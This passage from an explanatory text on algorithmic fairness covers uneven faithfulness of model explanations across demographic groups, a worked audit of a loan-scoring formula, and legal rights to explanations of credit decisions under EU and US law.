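They recommend the first four as a minimum for any deployed model. The fourth and sixth are valuable because they cover harms that equal attributions can hide. The third reveals nothing about the loan formula, which passes automatically because it doesn't take sex as an input. None of the six requires the auditor to check the records against an outside source such as payslips.

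### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

An auditor who relies on explanations also needs them to be about equally accurate for everyone. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how often simple explanatory models made the same prediction as the model they were explaining. These are their results for LIME and neural networks, in percentage points:

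| Prediction | People | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Two sexes | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps vary widely, so an auditor can't assume either that they are serious or that they are negligible. The worst-served group can also be the majority, as it was in the income data. With two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the overall average equals the difference between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population. In the income data, the shortfall was 6.9 and the difference was 20.6, so the better-served group made up about a third of the people.

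SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because its values always add up to the model's output. This doesn't mean the values are equally useful to everyone. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

These errors can mislead an auditor who measures fairness on a simple stand-in for the model. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the stand-in misstates the gap between two groups by the difference between its average errors on each group. If the bank approves 40% of women and 60% of men, and the stand-in approves 50% of women and 60% of men, the auditor finds a gap of 10 points instead of 20. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a stand-in can be wrong about many individual women and still give the correct gap.

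When the model was a neural network, retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it got wrong reduced the gaps between groups on three of the four datasets but didn't remove them. In simulations, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) found much larger gaps when a group's training data were unrepresentative, or when the relation between features and outcomes shifted, than when a group was merely small. Collecting more data of the same kind may therefore not help much.

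Explanations of language models have similar gaps. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, compared explanations of sentences about women and men, many of them identical except for words such as "she" and "he". They used six attribution methods, five models and seven measures of quality, and repeated each experiment five times. Explanation quality differed significantly between the sexes in 72.4% of 5,040 comparisons, and the difference was at least 0.2 standard deviations in 54.8%. Even for models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced data, more than 80% of comparisons were significant.

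The direction of the difference varied with the measure and the model, so the results don't show that explanations are generally worse for women. In two of the four datasets the task was to identify the sex of the people in a sentence, which made the gendered words unusually important. The largest model had about 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

A newer risk comes from using language models to turn SHAP values into letters that applicants can read. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write such letters about unfavourable decisions in lending, education and employment. In a dataset of Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. The small model GPT-4o mini presented it as a reason against the employee in 37 of 39 letters, apparently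 reflecting an assumption that more experience is better. More women than men had one to five years, so only 37% of women received letters that gave the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70% of men.

Hiding people's sex from the language model wouldn't have fixed this, because the errors came from the figures for experience. The researchers found 19 gaps in faithfulness, none of them in the two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. But when Claude was given the race of law school applicants, its letters told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that race or other protected attributes had played no role. These disclaimers took up space in letters of limited length. Non-white applicants' letters mentioned 14.7% of the less important features, compared with 28.0% when Claude wasn't given their race. A bank that sends such letters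 would need to audit them separately, even if its model and SHAP values had passed every test.

### An audit of the loan model

The loan formula is simple enough for an audit to go from the first question to the third. The regulator starts with the approval rates, which are 40% for women and 60% for men. It can conclude from these that the bank approves women less often and that chance probably isn't the reason. It can't yet say why, or whether the bank has done anything wrong.

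The regulator next calculates segmented attributions for the decisions instead of the scores, so that they add up to the gap in approvals, and uses the same baseline for everyone. Suppose the result is −30 percentage points for income and +10 for debt. The regulator can conclude that women's lower recorded incomes account for more than the whole gap, and that their lower debts offset part of that effect. The formula also shows that the bank applies one rule to everybody. Neither the attributions nor the formula shows whether the recorded incomes are accurate.

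The regulator compares the records with payslips. It finds that the bank understated the incomes of 20 of the women by $10,000 each by leaving out their second jobs. The men's records are correct. Each of these women should have scored 6 points more, which would have qualified eight of them for a loan. The regulator can now conclude that the bank wrongly rejected those eight women under its own rule. With correct records, it would have approved 48% of women, and the gap would have been 12 percentage points.

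| Evidence | Finding | What the regulator may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 40% of women, 60% of men | There is a gap, probably not due to chance | Its source |
| Attributions for the decisions | Income −30, debt +10 | Recorded income carries the gap | Whether the records are right |
| Payslips | 20 women's incomes too low | Errors cost eight women a loan and caused 8 of the 20 points | Whether the other 12 points are justified |

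A rough 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from 2 points in women's favour to 26 points in men's. The regulator can no longer be confident that the bank would approve women less often in future if it kept accurate records, but it can't rule that out.

For the applicants the regulator has examined, the other 12 points come from real differences in income and debt. The regulator can check whether the formula treats these differences accurately by comparing repayment among women and men who scored just above 60. If the women repay more often, the formula underestimates them, and the bank could correct it and lend to more women who would repay. If both repay equally often, there is no sign of such an error near the pass mark. The regulator then has to decide, based partly on the law, whether a lender may rely on an income difference that leaves women with fewer loans.

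## Which questions the law requires explanations to answer

Whether a lender may rely on an income difference that leaves women with fewer loans is partly a legal question, and in the United States the federal regulator changed its answer in 2026. The rejected applicant has legal rights too. These rarely depend on whether the bank's model is interpretable. They entitle someone to an answer, and the question varies from law to law:

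| Law | Who can ask | Question |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Someone subject to a fully automated decision | How did you use my data to reach this result? |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Someone harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system | What part did the system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act, notice of reasons | A rejected applicant for credit | What were the principal reasons? |
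| US: the same act, disparate impact (now disputed) | A regulator or affected applicants | Does a neutral policy harm one group more, without a good business reason? |

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that a high-risk system must be clear enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Even this standard refers to a particular audience, and it doesn't yet apply to credit scoring.

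### A refused phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Article 22 permits them in some cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, but that person can then demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

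A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she was entitled to more information. The agency sent nothing further, and the city authority in charge of enforcement decided that the agency had already done enough.

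She went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also included a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check its account. Someone who thinks that interpretability belongs to the model might have asked for the same information.

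The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons. They therefore have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result.

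Suppose the bank's formula alone decides who gets a loan. The formula isn't complex, so sending it to the rejected applicant with the pass mark and a sentence of explanation might be enough, but sending every weight of a neural network would not be. Counterfactuals, such as approval with a debt of $10,000 or an income of about $67,000, fit the Court's suggestion well for either model. The attributions −6 and −8 are a weaker answer, because they show which data counted against the applicant but not what would have changed the decision. The approval rates for women and men don't answer the question.

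The ruling also allows some people to see more than others. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

### Decisions that a person makes with a score

If a loan officer makes the final decision after looking at the score, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader, because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system". These systems generally include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The applicant can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already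 provides that right.

The formula can't fully answer this question, and neither can attributions or counterfactuals. Suppose the officer is allowed to approve people who score below 60 but turned this applicant down for having just changed jobs. The job change would then be a main element of the decision, although the formula has no term for it. The bank would have to explain how its staff use scores, as well as how the model calculates them.

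It is unclear whether the applicant can use this right yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed parts of the AI Act, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify uses such as credit scoring as high-risk, and the requirements for those systems, do not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a chapter that lawmakers did not postpone, so on a literal reading it already applies. But a bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

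The same amendment makes some group fairness metrics easier to calculate. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an overview of the changes, notes that testing for discrimination can require sensitive data that the GDPR restricts, such as ethnic origin. Organisations now have a broader legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This helps an auditor but doesn't give the applicant a right to see the results.

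### The principal reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, a rejected credit applicant has a right to reasons whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons specifically. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, as in "You scored 44 and needed 60," even if that is true.

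In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes the regulation, advised lenders that their duty to give specific reasons applies however complex their algorithms are. Under this guidance, a lender that can't identify the actual reasons for its model's decisions shouldn't use the model to make them. An agency can withdraw guidance more easily than a regulation, but the duty comes from the regulation.

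The regulation's official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons for a low score. Both compare the points the applicant received for each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. For the loan formula, both methods produce SHAP values, each with a different baseline.

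Suppose the applicants who barely pass have an average income of 7 and an average debt of 5.5, the same values as one of the borderline applicants used as a baseline earlier.

| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Reasons for the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −6 | −8 | Mainly debt, then income |
| Applicants who just pass | −18 | +2 | Income only |

The bank may lawfully use either method, so the applicant could receive either answer. The choice of method matters even more for a model with dozens of inputs, because the official interpretation suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

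A counterfactual is a less reliable way to meet this duty. If the bank reports only the easiest change, it may leave out a principal reason, which the official interpretation forbids. A bank that gives "too much debt" as a reason also doesn't have to say how much less debt would have been enough. The reasons must come from the model that made the decision, since attributions can change when the bank retrains it.

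### Whether effects count as discrimination

None of these rights covers the regulator's question about women's lower approval rate. For decades Regulation B recognised disparate impact, a form of discrimination that doesn't require intent. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) says it covers lending policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification.

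In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact as far as possible. A year later the CFPB removed it from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics, and according to KPMG (2026), the agency reasoned that these words do not refer to the effects of an action.

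The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) and others sued in May, arguing that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent interpretation by Congress, regulators and courts. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second lawsuit in October. A new regulation can't settle what the act means, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considered it unclear whether courts would accept the agency's reading.

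The evidence the regulator needs depends on who is right. If effects count, the central fact is the gap in approval rates, which is still 12 percentage points after the bank corrects its records. The bank would then have to use repayment data to justify considering income and debt. The formula would help mainly by showing which inputs account for the gap.

If only treatment "on the basis of" sex counts, the formula becomes the main evidence, because it shows that the bank gives a woman and a man with the same figures the same score. The difference in approval rates would then be at most a reason to look further. The regulator might still want to know whether someone at the bank chose the inputs to exclude women, which the bank's internal emails might show but no explanation of the model could.

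### Justification, recourse and contestability

People who ask for explanations can have very different purposes. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three:

- **Justification** concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all. It depends on the model's record across everyone it affects, and the organisation and its experts have to supply the evidence.
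- **Recourse** is the ability to get a better decision in future. Someone who seeks it usually takes for granted that the model is working properly.
- **Contestability** is the provision of information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision.

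A disparate impact claim concerns whether a practice is justified. The Court of Justice based its reading of the GDPR on people's ability to contest decisions, although the counterfactual explanations it suggested are best known as a tool for recourse, which means showing people what they could change to get a different decision. Wachter and colleagues hoped counterfactuals would serve both purposes, but Huang and Grote argue that they serve recourse much better.

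Part of their argument is that the two purposes call for different counterfactuals. Useful advice refers to something the person can change, such as debt, while evidence of discrimination usually refers to something they can't easily change, such as sex or race. The bank that used a separate formula for women rejected a woman with an income of 6 and a debt of 4. She would have got the loan if she had owed about $8,600 less, which helps if she wants to reapply. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Only the second statement gives her grounds to challenge the decision, and a program that searches for the smallest change in income or debt will never produce it.

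Checking one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that would still reject someone if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,023 combinations to check.

Counterfactuals are also an unreliable way to find wrong data. Suppose the bank recorded the rejected applicant's debt as $50,000 when it was really $10,000. With the correct figure, the score would have been 60. If the bank says a debt of $10,000 would have been low enough, the applicant will realise something is wrong. If it says an income of about $67,000 would have been high enough, that is equally true of the model but doesn't reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their records instead. In the EU, as the Court of Justice noted, a separate part of Article 15 already gives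 people access to their data.

Sometimes a model is generally accurate and its data are correct, but its prediction is wrong for one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, with the counterfactual explanation that he would not be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it. He can use the counterfactual to dispute the prediction if he knows enough about iron and his illness to see its relevance.

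### Who gets to choose the question

Phrases such as "meaningful information" leave lenders some freedom to decide which question to answer. Hummel and colleagues also note that the AI Act imposes obligations without concrete technical requirements. A lender could use this freedom to give true but harmless answers. For example, the bank with two formulas could tell the woman about her debt and not mention her sex. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

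One reply is that the purpose of a law limits the choice of explanation. An explanation that left out the separate formula for women would not describe the principles the bank actually applied, so it should fail the Court of Justice's test. But the applicant would first have to suspect that something was missing. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose requiring the explanation that best shows why the organisation made its decision. Huang and Grote think this is too narrow, because someone's race may have changed the outcome without being the main reason for it, which they think should be enough to contest the decision.

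Their own solution is to let each applicant test a limited number of counterfactuals of their choice on the model, so the woman could enter "male" and see the result. A case worker with legal and technical knowledge would help people who don't know what to try.

This would make it harder for a bank to avoid awkward questions, but it has drawbacks. Repeated queries can reveal sensitive information or let someone reconstruct the model, so Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries. Case workers are expensive, and people who are already well off may be better able to use what they learn to manipulate their scores. Huang and Grote leave open how far these drawbacks are acceptable, and warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution on their own.

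A law could require lenders to run the obvious queries themselves, such as changing the applicant's sex wherever the model uses it, so that applicants don't have to. This test would expose the bank with two formulas, but the women whose second jobs are missing from the first bank's records would still need to see their own data.
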